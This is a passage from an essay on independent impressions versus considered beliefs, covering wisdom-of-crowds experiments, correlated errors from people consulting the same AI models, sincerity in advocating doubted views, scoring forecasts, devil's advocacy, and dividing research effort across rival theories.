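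Allan Hazlett argues that non-deferential belief is itself socially valuable because it supports the independence that groups need. On Barnett's reading, Hazlett suggests that someone in Ash's position might even have a reason to believe her original answer. Barnett replies that she has a reason to vote for that answer while remaining more confident that it is wrong. Skipper similarly thinks a group can benefit from independent votes while its members still benefit from deferential beliefs.

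This reply seems right wherever a group can ask for impressions and people can still report them. A belief's usefulness to the team doesn't make it more likely to be true, so it is a poor reason for Ash to believe p. But Barnett and Skipper assume that people have formed careful impressions, and Hazlett's view is stronger if people stop doing so once they expect to overrule them. A juror who has decided to trust the foreman may not listen closely to the evidence, and will then have little to contribute when someone asks what she thinks.

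### The Estimize experiment

Good field evidence shows that seeing other people's forecasts can make individuals more accurate and the group less accurate. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where professionals, students and amateurs forecast companies' earnings per share. Their main data covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings releases from 730 firms between March 2012 and March 2015. Before forecasting, users could view a page showing the current average and everyone's forecasts, and the site recorded whether they did.

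Forecasts by people who had looked at others' forecasts first were more accurate on average. But when Da and Huang grouped the forecasts for each earnings release by whether the forecaster had looked, the average of those made without looking was closer to the actual earnings 59% of the time.

Moving toward someone else's forecast can make a user more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share. One user forecasts 90, and a second would say 114 on her own. Their average is 102, which is off by 2. If the second user sees the 90 first and moves halfway toward it, she says 102. Her own error falls from 14 cents to 2, but the average becomes 96, which is off by 4, because her error no longer cancels out the first user's.

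Da and Huang express this as an exact identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. In the example, it rises from 148 − 144 = 4 before the second user looks to 52 − 36 = 16 afterwards, while the average squared error of the individual forecasts falls from 148 to 52.

People who look at others' forecasts may differ from people who don't, so in 2015 Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize. They hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users on randomly chosen stocks, then matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the others' forecasts. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the truth in 62 of the 103 releases. If hiding the forecasts made no difference,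 at least 62 wins would happen by chance about one time in 40, so this is fairly strong evidence.

In a pilot covering 13 of those releases, the blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as they had submitted them. The average of their blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the same users' revised forecasts for ten stocks, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one.

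Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. Roddel (2019), in *Following the crowd*, a University of Notre Dame article about the study, reports that the site's average forecast beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment, when users could see each other's forecasts, and 64% of the time in the year after the switch, when they couldn't. These figures therefore don't come from the randomized part of the study. Da and Huang compared the same stocks in the same quarters of the year and found that the improvement wasn't due to a larger number of forecasts, but other things at Estimize could have changed between the two periods.

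The blind users weren't entirely independent, because they could still see Wall Street's forecast. That probably helped, since it gave people with little information a sensible starting point. The site removed only the influence its users had on each other, some of which was undeserved. The users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, yet later forecasts tended to follow theirs, and their early errors persisted in the final average.

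Estimize users also showed egocentric discounting, giving their own information more weight than would have been best for their individual accuracy. Da and Huang suggest that this overconfidence helped the group because it kept more of what each user knew in the average.

### When social influence helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion about influence. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, first alone and then, except in a control group, after seeing other people's answers. They randomly assigned participants to the control group, a decentralized network in which everyone had equal influence, or a centralized one in which a few people had much more. Group estimates improved in the decentralized networks, but influence could make them worse in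 the centralized ones.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. If each sees the average and moves halfway toward it, they now say 115, 130 and 145. Their guesses are closer together, but the average is still 130. If the person who guessed 100 is confident and doesn't move while the others do, the average falls to 125. So in a decentralized network, the group's answer improves if people nearer the truth move less, which is how Becker and colleagues explain their result.

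Now suppose everyone sees only the guess of 160 and moves halfway toward it. Their guesses become 130, 145 and 160, which average 145. If they had all seen only the guess of 100, the average would have fallen to 115, so a centralized group's average depends heavily on who is at the centre.

Estimize looks more like the centralized case, since early and much-viewed forecasts had extra influence. The order also differed, because Becker and colleagues' participants always wrote down their own answer first, while Estimize users could see other forecasts before forming any view. Order can't fully explain the results, though, since users in the Estimize pilot also wrote down their own forecast first, and their revisions usually made the average worse. Centralization seems more important, but the pilot covered too few stocks (13) to settle the question.

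A larger experiment also suggests that what people see of others' answers matters. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected about 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions from about 1,700 people. Before answering, some participants saw the group's running answer, some the three most recent answers, and some three answers from the most confident people. A control group saw none.

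On multiple-choice questions, the most popular answer was correct 72% of the time in the control group but 67% when people could see which answer was leading. Seeing recent or confident answers made no significant difference. The first three people to answer each question never saw anyone else's answer, so a bad start was due to chance. Only the groups that saw the leading answer failed to recover from a bad start.

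The results for numerical questions were less clear, because whether influence did harm depends partly on how you measure accuracy. The group that saw the running median ranked lower against individuals than the control group did, but its average error was smaller, at 19% of the true value compared with 22%.

*When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and found that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depends on how the initial estimates are spread out as well as on the shape of the network. Suppose four people guess 90, 100, 110 and 500 when the answer is 100. Their average is 200, and three of the four are closer to the truth than that. The group would probably do better by adopting the guess of one member chosen at random, even though that is a very centralized form of influence.

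Discussion lets people share reasons as well as numbers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) describes the established result that averaging the estimates small groups agree on after discussion is more accurate than averaging the estimates of many separate individuals. This resembles Skipper's paired advisers, since people give up some independence within each group for better answers, while the groups remain independent of each other.

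Seeing teammates' forecasts may still make forecasters' errors less independent. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams, according to *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Those who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, but the pattern suggests that forecasters can learn the same methods without losing their independence.

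### Consulting the same AI model

A group whose members all ask the same AI model is like Skipper's voters who share one adviser. Each person may become more accurate while the group becomes less accurate. For example, if 99 independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopted the answers of a model that is right 90% of the time, each person would be right more often, but the majority's accuracy would fall to 90%. Real groups would lose less accuracy this way, because their members already share some errors.

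Using different models may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By a standard formula, n equally accurate forecasts whose errors have correlation r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so the three models were worth about 1.2.

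That probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If several excellent forecasters all give heads a probability of 0.5 on a coin toss, their errors will match perfectly, even though none of them has made a mistake.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters on Metaculus and found none. But the test compared forecasts from just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with forecasts from about three months afterwards, when few people can have relied on it. The test also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated.

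Experiments that give people an AI model have had mixed results. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six events with help from a chatbot. Two versions that gave forecasting advice improved individual accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a weaker chatbot that gave none. The researchers expected the advice to make forecasts more alike and the group's forecast worse, but their data didn't consistently show this. With only six questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

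*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers in which those who consulted ChatGPT made more optimistic and less accurate stock predictions than those who consulted peers. If a model pushes everyone in the same direction, averaging their forecasts can't remove that error. But this result is about the size and direction of the managers' errors, and isn't a direct measure of how independent those errors were.

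The most direct evidence comes from two field experiments in which He, Li and colleagues (2025, *Tool and Trainer?*) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In one, they randomly gave novices the same AI system during training, the diagnostic task, both or neither. Novices who trained with the AI became more accurate, whether or not they had it during the task. But training with it led to more shared errors than using it during the task did, so pooling the novices' diagnoses helped less. In the other experiment, novices who had used the AI for earlier diagnoses were later more accurate without it and shared fewer errors.

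A shared model doesn't always make people's errors more alike, because novices may misread the same difficult scan in the same way, and a good model can help them avoid some of those mistakes. But novices who trained with the model may all have learned to look for the same features and later missed the same cases. Shared training did no such harm in the Good Judgment Project, perhaps because the forecasters learned general methods, while the novices learned what a cancer looks like.

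A group can also ask for people's impressions before it uses an AI model. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the usual method, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

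Using an independent second person as a tiebreaker helped mostly when the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw correct advice that contradicted them adopted it only 34% of the time, while the tiebreakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Letting people decide after seeing the advice worked better when the AI was wrong, because they rejected 80% of bad advice that contradicted them and the tiebreakers rejected only 47%. But the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so using tiebreakers gained more accuracy than it lost.

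The alternative uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the improvement may come from the extra opinion rather than from independence. A fairer test would also give the usual arrangement a second person, who sees the AI's advice before breaking the tie.

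## What listeners make of a view the speaker does not fully believe

A group that asks its members to vote on their impressions knows what the votes mean. But in ordinary discussion, people seldom say whether they are giving their independent impression or their all-things-considered belief, and listeners normally assume that speakers believe what they say. If Ash tells her teammates "The answer is p" when she thinks it is probably not-p, she has kept her contribution independent, but she may have misled them.

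### Whether the speaker is sincere

In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett presents this problem as a dilemma for philosophers. Able people dispute most of the interesting claims in philosophy, so a philosopher who gives weight to disagreement shouldn't believe her own controversial views. She is irrational if she believes them anyway, but if she doesn't, she seems no more sincere than a competitive debater defending an assigned side.

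Barnett replies that a view can be sincerely yours even if you don't believe it, as long as you reached it through your own thinking. Suppose you get 74% of a certain kind of maths problem right, and believing something requires being more than 75% sure of it. Then you don't quite believe your answers, but they are still yours in a way that the debater's position isn't hers.

Barnett thinks this can hold even when your credence is below 0.5. In his example, Pat is a physicalist, who thinks the mind is entirely physical. Then most philosophers come to favour dualism, which denies this. Pat studies their arguments and finds them unimpressive. Her credence in physicalism may have to fall below 0.5, but it would be strange for her to become a dualist just because it was now popular.

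So Pat isn't pretending when she defends physicalism, but she can still mislead people. A student who hears her say "Physicalism is true" and thinks she believes it may end up more confident of physicalism than she is.

Elizabeth Jackson, in *How Low Can You Go?*, objects that commitment without belief is spineless. She imagines telling "Conciliationist Cam" that she believes factory farming is immoral. Cam answers that she can't rationally believe this because philosophers disagree, but that she may still act as if it were true. This is little comfort to her, because she wanted to take a stand on whether it is true. Jackson thinks the commitment is weaker still if it applies only in some settings. For example, someone might tell a conference that a theory of justification is correct, then admit over drinks to being only 40% confident of it.

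Jackson thinks philosophers should keep believing their theories but lower their credences in them. On her account, believing something means representing the world as being that way, while a credence tracks the evidence, so a person can rationally believe a theory with a credence of 0.4. The speaker can then honestly say "I believe it", but most listeners will infer a credence well above 0.5 and be as wrong about the speaker as the student was about Pat.

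The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, answers the charge of spinelessness partly by agreeing with Jackson about factory farming. Fleisher thinks people can know that it is wrong from seeing that the animals suffer, and that those who enjoy eating meat have a motive to think otherwise. Their opinion can be discounted for that reason, like that of Aksel's father at the music contest. But there is no such reason to discount the opponents of an abstract theory of knowledge, and Fleisher thinks humility then requires giving up belief in the theory.

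That leaves endorsement, Fleisher's term for a researcher's commitment to a theory during inquiry. A researcher can endorse a theory while having a low credence in it. Pat's case suggests that such a commitment can be more stable than a belief. She kept her impression when philosophical fashion changed, but a belief that properly accounted for other philosophers' views would have changed too.

### Assertions that advocate and assertions that inform

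Fleisher answers the charge of insincerity by distinguishing two kinds of assertion that researchers make. Someone who reports the result of an experiment makes an evidential assertion. She expects her audience to believe it because she says so, and she needs strong grounds for it. A researcher makes an advocacy assertion when she asserts one side of an open controversy. She expects others to debate her position, not to adopt it on her word. Her listeners know this, so they don't assume she believes it and she doesn't deceive them.

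Fleisher supports this by pointing out that sincerity doesn't always require belief. If you tell a guest "Go home!" while wanting him to stay, you are insincere even if you believe he will go. Fleisher concludes that being sincere means intending not to deceive the people you are cooperating with, and that what this requires depends on what they expect of you.

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, make a similar case for science. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, whose careful research suggests an important new hypothesis. She knows that the existing studies, taken together, don't support it, and she doesn't fully believe it, but she argues for it in a leading journal. The reviewers are sceptical too, but they think the work is good and worth publishing. Later research shows that the hypothesis is false. Dang and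 Bright think Zahra did what a scientist should do.

They also give the real example of the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print between 1907 and 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. He knew that other physicists had strong evidence for a rival theory that the rays were pulses in the ether. In 1908 he wrote in *Nature* that experimental proof about gamma rays "almost surely" settled the matter for X-rays as well. But in a private letter in 1910, he called his theory the best model available and added, "I have no right to claim more." In 1912 an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which Bragg's theory could not explain.

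The letter shows that Bragg was less sure in private than he had sounded in print, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved his theory. Someone can call a theory the best model available and also think it more likely than any other. Zahra is the clearer example, though her conclusion isn't an independent impression in Aird's sense. The earlier studies are core evidence, so an independent impression would take them into account, and hers might well be that her hypothesis is false. In her paper she reports what one study suggests, and other specialists know to read it that way.

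People outside a field often don't know that its researchers may publish claims they don't fully believe. In Nautilus' *How to Make Sense of Contradictory Science Papers*, Dang and Bright acknowledge that many people expect researchers at least to believe what they publish. Their academic paper sets a different standard for testimony to the public and policy-makers, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They warn that a layperson who followed only specialist journals might conclude that scientists often report falsehoods.

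Fleisher also grants that a speaker's real audience may not be the one she had in mind, a problem philosophers call context collapse. Fleisher proposes keeping the practice of advocacy and teaching people how journals and conferences differ from settings where philosophers address outsiders. That may work for theories of knowledge, because few outsiders read those journals. It is less promising for AI risk, because researchers debate it on public forums and in interviews that officials and journalists can follow. A minister may hear "AI will probably kill us" as an expert's warning when the researcher's colleagues would hear a claim offered for debate. Fleisher thinks anyone who gives policy advice should rely on their credences, but a researcher addressing colleagues and officials at once can't do that for the officials alone.

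A report of an impression fits neither of Fleisher's categories neatly. When Ash says "I got p," she believes that she got p, and she wants her teammates to count this as evidence but not to adopt p on her word. Her report is sincere. The problem starts when she shortens it to "It's p." A speaker can avoid most of this problem by saying "I get p" or "the arguments seem to me to favour p," and asserting p outright only when she believes it. In public, she should put the qualifier in the same sentence as the claim, because people who quote her will probably leave out a disclaimer at the top of the page.

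### When only some people give way

In 2023, the philosopher Alex Worsnip described a problem that labels don't solve: if some people moderate their views when others disagree and some never do, the stubborn ones gain influence as a result.

Suppose a town council sets its budget for flood defences by averaging the sums its members propose. Half the members, whom Worsnip would call Twisters, conclude from their own reasoning that the town should spend £10 million. The other half, the Stickers, conclude that it should spend £2 million. The Twisters regard the Stickers as equally good judges, so they move halfway towards the Stickers' figure and propose £6 million. The Stickers ignore the disagreement and propose £2 million. The average is £4 million, but it would have been £6 million if both groups had moved halfway or if neither had moved.

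The Twisters can't dismiss the Stickers just for refusing to listen, because a person who never listens may still be right about floods more often than chance. If you are right about 90% of yes-or-no questions on some subject, and someone who is right about 60% of them independently disagrees with you, your credence in your answer should fall to about 86%.

The Twisters then face a dilemma. If they propose £6 million, which they now think best, they reward the Stickers for ignoring evidence. If they propose £10 million to pull the average back up, they are voting strategically for a sum they no longer think best, and on many accounts of democracy, citizens should be sincere about what they support.

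Worsnip proposes that everyone vote according to their personal take, which is roughly their independent impression. The Twisters would then vote for £10 million because a fair procedure gives each person's take equal weight, and they would do the same if the Stickers were open-minded. The council would spend £6 million, the sum the Twisters now think best.

This works less well when the groups are unequal. Suppose the council is voting on a single flood barrier. Six members favour it on their own reasoning. The other four, who are engineers, oppose it, and the six trust the engineers' judgment far more than their own. If everyone votes on their independent impression, the council builds a barrier that all ten members believe is probably a mistake. This doesn't refute Worsnip's argument, which is about fairness, but a council that also cares about being right would need some way to give the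 engineers' views more weight.

A similar distortion can happen in discussion, without a vote. Suppose the Twisters meet the Stickers every month and move halfway toward them each time. Their estimate falls from £10 million to £6 million, then to £4 million, £3 million and £2.5 million, although the Stickers have said nothing new since the first meeting. The Twisters should adjust only once for the same disagreement, but they can easily repeat the adjustment if nobody remembers where they started. A chair can prevent this by writing down everyone's impression before the first discussion and returning to that list whenever the group combines its views. The chair should also ask anyone who gives a new figure whether an argument changed their mind or whether they were deferring.

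The problem is harder to solve when only one side reads the other's evidence. Suppose the Twisters respond to the disagreement by reading the reports that persuaded the Stickers, and find them fairly good. Their own reasoning now supports £6 million. The Stickers read nothing from the other side and still propose £2 million, so the average is again £4 million. Reporting personal takes doesn't help, because the Twisters' take has changed too. They could get an average of £6 million only by proposing £10 million, which neither their reasoning nor their belief now supports.

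Unequal curiosity will probably always cause some problems of this kind. A group can reduce them by giving all its members the same evidence before asking what they think, as a court does with jurors. This won't make a stubborn member read the evidence with an open mind, but it makes it harder for anyone to gain influence by not having looked at it.

### Scoring both numbers

A speaker who gives two numbers can also claim to have been right however things turn out. Suppose her impression is that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and her all-things-considered belief is 20%. She can cite the first number if the event happens and the second if it doesn't. Hinton's two published figures are far enough apart to allow this, whatever he intended.

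The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how much she could gain. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose she gives the same two numbers for 100 events, and 20 of them happen. Her beliefs score 0.16 on average and her impressions 0.41. But if she can choose the better number after each event, her average is 0.05, and someone who gave both 0 and 1 for every event could claim a perfect score without knowing anything about the events.

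The remedy is to score impressions and beliefs separately. In the 2017 post that distinguished the two, Katja Grace asked whether people should keep a separate track record for each. Grace first guessed that this would help a little, but probably not enough to be worth the effort, since people hardly manage to keep any track records. On reflection, Grace found several reasons to think it might help more.

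Forming good impressions and combining everyone's impressions well may be different skills. Suppose Mara's impressions score 0.16 and her all-things-considered beliefs 0.15, while Tom's score 0.25 and 0.12 (lower is better). Tom's impressions are no more accurate than saying 50% every time, but he is good at judging whom to trust. Tom is the better person to ask if you want a final answer, but you will probably learn more from Mara if you are combining several people's views. If you had recorded only their beliefs, you would rank Tom first for both purposes.

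Grace also argued that impressions are more useful to score than beliefs. You use a track record to decide how much weight to give each source when you form your own belief, and it is simpler to learn which sources are good than which mixtures of sources are good. Yet people mostly hear each other's beliefs, because someone whose impression differs from her belief suspects that the impression is wrong and expects to look bad if she advertises it.

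Scoring strengthens that incentive. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards people for stating what they believe. The speaker who believes 20% expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 20% as her impression, but 0.41 if she reports her actual impression of 70%. If her reputation depends on her impressions, she has good reason to mix other people's opinions into them. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the more people anticipate others' opinions in their first estimates, the more accurate their record of impressions will look and the less useful it will be.

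An organiser should record and date each forecaster's independent impression before the forecaster sees anyone else's figure, and record the all-things-considered belief afterwards. Prizes should depend on the accuracy of the beliefs, or on how much each person's impression improved the group's combined forecast. The organiser can still use the recorded impressions to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. For claims such as human extinction, nobody can score either number in time to be useful, so a speaker's track record has to come from less dramatic questions that are settled sooner.

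### Whether a doubted view can move anyone

An impression might also fail to influence a discussion because listeners know the speaker doubts it. The closest evidence comes from the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, who compared devil's advocates, who were assigned to argue against a group, with people who really disagreed with it.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned from the first ballot that two others also preferred a low award. In some groups, another person, B, argued for a high award. Participants learned either that B believed this or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written B's arguments in advance, so they were identical either way. Afterwards, participants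 listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and coded each as the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read.

The devil's advocate mostly prompted participants to think of more support for the view they already held, while the real dissenter led them to consider the case more broadly. Both made the same arguments, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about the speaker.

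That experiment left participants unsure what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one agreed with the position assigned to them, knew that another disagreed with it, and didn't know what the third thought. This time the researchers also measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. The real dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates. Varol (2018) adds that research has found little difference in original thinking between groups with an appointed devil's advocate and groups with no dissenter.

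These results are less discouraging than they first appear for someone who argues for an impression while doubting it. The devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position still had less effect than a real dissenter, so belief was not enough to make dissent effective, and playing an assigned role seems to have weakened it. Someone who reports an impression speaks because the question looks different to her, not because she is playing a role.

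Nemeth's explanation also gives Ash some hope. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is only pretending. You can argue with Ash about her impression, because if you find a mistake in her working, her answer will change. Nemeth adds that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that even one challenger who turns out to be wrong frees other people to disagree, so stating an impression the speaker doubts might free them too.

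On the other hand, Ash has told everyone that she thinks they are probably right, which Nemeth's real dissenters didn't do. Her teammates may stop listening after hearing that. Nemeth and her colleagues didn't test a dissenter like Ash, so their experiments don't show whether listeners would treat her more like a real dissenter or a devil's advocate. An experiment could easily test this by keeping the arguments the same and adding a dissenter who says, "This is how it looks to me, though I'd bet on your answer."

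Devil's advocates can sometimes help, though. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option if their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. This suggests that role-play can help a group use a disagreement it already has, even if it can't replace one.

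When no one in a group really disagrees, the group can still ask someone to do more than role-play dissent for ten minutes. Nemeth describes an investment firm where, after the firm chooses a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answers questions about it. Nemeth calls this something like a clone of real dissent, because the writer has to think seriously about being mistaken. Writing the memo may also change the writer's own impression, which a brief role-play is unlikely to do.

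Someone whose impression differs from the experts' can argue for it without misleading anyone if she admits her doubts at the start. If she hid them until the argument was over, her listeners would assume she believed what she was arguing. She might begin with "I keep getting a different answer, and I'd like someone to show me where I go wrong." This is honest, and it gives the others a reason to examine her reasoning. She can then make the best case she has, and tell them which answer she would bet on when the group is ready to decide.

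## Accepting or pursuing a minority view without believing it

Someone can defend a view at a meeting and drop it afterwards, but finding out whether the view is right may take years. A researcher who tries has to design experiments around the view, turn down other work and persuade someone to fund the research, and she may do all this while thinking the view is probably false. Philosophers have described several attitudes that could make this reasonable.

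### Acceptance and pursuit

Acceptance means adopting a claim as a premise for some purpose, which doesn't require believing it. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter quotes the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who calls it "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". Soter's example is a lawyer who believes on the evidence that her client is guilty but accepts that he is innocent while she tries the case.

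The lawyer can choose to accept that her client is innocent, but she can't choose to believe it. Her reason for accepting it is professional and doesn't depend on how likely it is to be true. She can also stop accepting it when she leaves the courtroom. Beliefs don't normally depend on the setting, and Soter remarks that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. Cohen also thought that acceptance, unlike belief, doesn't come in degrees. A lawyer who is only 10% confident that her client is innocent still argues that he is innocent, without qualification.

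Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, ties acceptance more closely to planning. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to take something for granted in one context and not in another. For example, a builder who has to finish a roof before winter may plan on the assumption that the timber will arrive late, although she thinks it will probably arrive on time. Bratman distinguishes this from mere supposition and from pretence, since the builder acts on the assumption by, for instance, ordering tarpaulins.

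The lawyer and the builder both still rely on their beliefs. The lawyer believes that trials work better when every defendant has an advocate, and the builder believes that a delay is likely enough to be worth preparing for. Acceptance lets you act on a claim you don't believe, but you still need beliefs to decide whether to accept it.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew a related distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. By accepting a theory he meant something closer to judging it the best so far. Pursuing a theory means working to extend or apply it. Laudan thought a scientist could reasonably accept the theory that had solved the most problems while pursuing a younger rival that was solving them faster. A theory's pursuit-worthiness is how much it deserves to be worked on, and this can be high even when the theory is unlikely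 to be true.

Kitcher (1990) notes in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that if you want to have true beliefs yourself, it seems you should pursue the theory you think most likely, because working from a false theory tends to lead to more falsehoods. He thinks working on the less likely theory begins to look rational only once other people are working on the same question, so someone alone on an island would have less reason to do it.

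### Fleisher's endorsement

Fleisher combines the two ideas in his notion of endorsement, a provisional kind of acceptance. It is guided mainly by the aims of inquiry, while the lawyer's acceptance is guided by her professional duties.

Fleisher defines endorsement by what it typically leads a person to do within a field of research. Someone who endorses a theory is ready to assert it without qualification, feels obliged to defend it, uses it as a premise in further reasoning, and plans their research partly around it. They stick with it through setbacks, though it must remain a live option, meaning they don't know it to be false. They do all this to help inquiry succeed. Fleisher says "typically" because a person can endorse a theory without meeting every one of these conditions.

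Researchers can accept or pursue a theory without having a credence above 0.5 in it. In a field with five serious rival theories, perhaps none deserves a credence that high. If researchers could commit only to theories they thought more likely than not, nobody in that field could commit to any of the five.

A researcher who endorses an unlikely theory needs a reason other than evidence that it is true. Fleisher calls such reasons "inquisitive" and describes two main kinds. Some concern the theory's promise. It may be easy to test or come with an analogy that suggests new experiments, as John Dalton's atomic theory did when chemists pictured atoms as pieces of shot or billiard balls. Others are social. Working on the theory may spread a field's effort more sensibly, prevent a premature consensus or provoke a useful argument.

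A reason to pursue a theory can also be evidence against it. If nobody else is working on a theory, that is some reason to think it false, since other competent people have presumably considered it and moved on. But it can also be a reason to work on the theory, because the first person to try may learn more than the fiftieth person working on a rival theory.

Inquisitive reasons can also differ between people. Somebody who invented a theory will probably work harder on it than anyone else. Fleisher treats an independent impression in the same way. If a theory keeps seeming right to you, you will be more motivated to develop it and quicker to notice evidence for it and objections to its rivals. That gives you a reason to pursue it that a colleague with a different impression lacks, even if you both have the same credence in it.

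Barnett objected that endorsement mixes a person's own view with other people's, because she may consider her colleagues' opinions when deciding what to endorse. Fleisher agrees but replies that a researcher can still report her impression separately when a group wants to combine its members' judgments. So Ash could have the impression that p, a credence of 0.25 in p, and a research project based on a third, untested answer.

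Catherine Elgin and Sanford Goldberg have proposed similar attitudes. Elgin's acceptance is a willingness to use a claim as a premise or a basis for action when your aim is to understand something. This is close to endorsement, but Fleisher says more about defending a theory and about the reasons for choosing one. Goldberg distinguishes the attitude, which he calls speculation, from the activity of championing a view in debate. Someone who speculates that p doesn't believe it but thinks it more likely than not, so a researcher whose credence in p is 0.05 can't speculate that p.

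Fleisher's main example of a good endorsement is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when the consensus was that it was false. Pursuing it hindered their careers, but they turned out to be right. Stories like this are a poor guide to how often such projects succeed, because few people tell the stories of those that failed. Fleisher requires that the chance of success be high enough to justify the risk, but doesn't say how to judge this.

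### Why a field should split its effort

Kitcher begins with an imaginary version of the chemical revolution. At noon on 23 April 1787, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory of burning from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises that of Lavoisier's new chemistry from 0.49 to 0.51. If chemists all work on whichever theory is more probable, they all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist has responded correctly to the evidence, but anyone in charge of the field would have wanted some of them working on each theory both before and after noon.

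To show how many, Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use one of two methods, and the chance that a method works rises with the number of people using it, but by less each time:

chance that method i succeeds with n people = pᵢ(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

Here pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited help, and k measures how quickly extra help stops making a difference. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances can be added.

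Suppose there are 20 chemists, method I has a maximum chance of 0.6, method II has a maximum of 0.3, and k is 0.2. Each new person then closes about 18% of the gap between a method's current chance and its maximum. If all 20 use method I, the field's chance of success is 59%. The 20th person adds about a quarter of a percentage point, but would add 5.4 points by being the first to try method II. The best division is 12 people on method I and eight on method II, which raises the chance to 78.5%.

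Whether the chemists should split between the two methods depends on how many there are. If there are four or fewer, all of them should use method I. A fifth should start on method II, because she would add 5.4 points there, compared with 4.9 on method I.

Kitcher also considers chemists who care only about winning a prize, which everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get. Some would move to method II because it is less crowded. In this example, nobody gains by moving once 15 people are on method I and five are on method II, and the field's chance of success is then 76%. So selfish chemists can do much better than a group in which everyone conscientiously uses the more promising method.

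Rival theories are harder to model than rival methods, because working on a false theory can make things worse. In Kitcher's version, a field in which everyone works on the true theory gains some amount u₁, and a field in which everyone works on the false one loses the same amount. If enough people work on both, the field gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided the true theory overcomes its current problems, which happens with probability p. Otherwise it gains nothing. If the theories' probabilities are q₁ and q₂, splitting is better when:

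p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose u₂ is half of u₁. If the theories' probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, splitting is better as long as p is above 0.2. But if they are 0.95 and 0.05, splitting can't be better even if p is 1. This version is much less favourable to very unlikely theories, though that partly reflects the assumption that a field loses exactly as much by being wrong as it gains by being right. A field that would lose far more than it would gain has a stronger reason to split.

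All these calculations assume that people know how many others are working on each project and how quickly the returns diminish. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when they don't. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with equal rewards. With full information, most chose the harder project, because the easier one already had enough people. Muldoon and Weisberg then let each scientist see only the choices of others within a certain distance on a map 35 units square. When scientists could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project, and when they could see less than seven, nobody chose the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues acts as if the field were small, and in a small field everyone should work on the easier project.

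### When sharing evidence ends inquiry early

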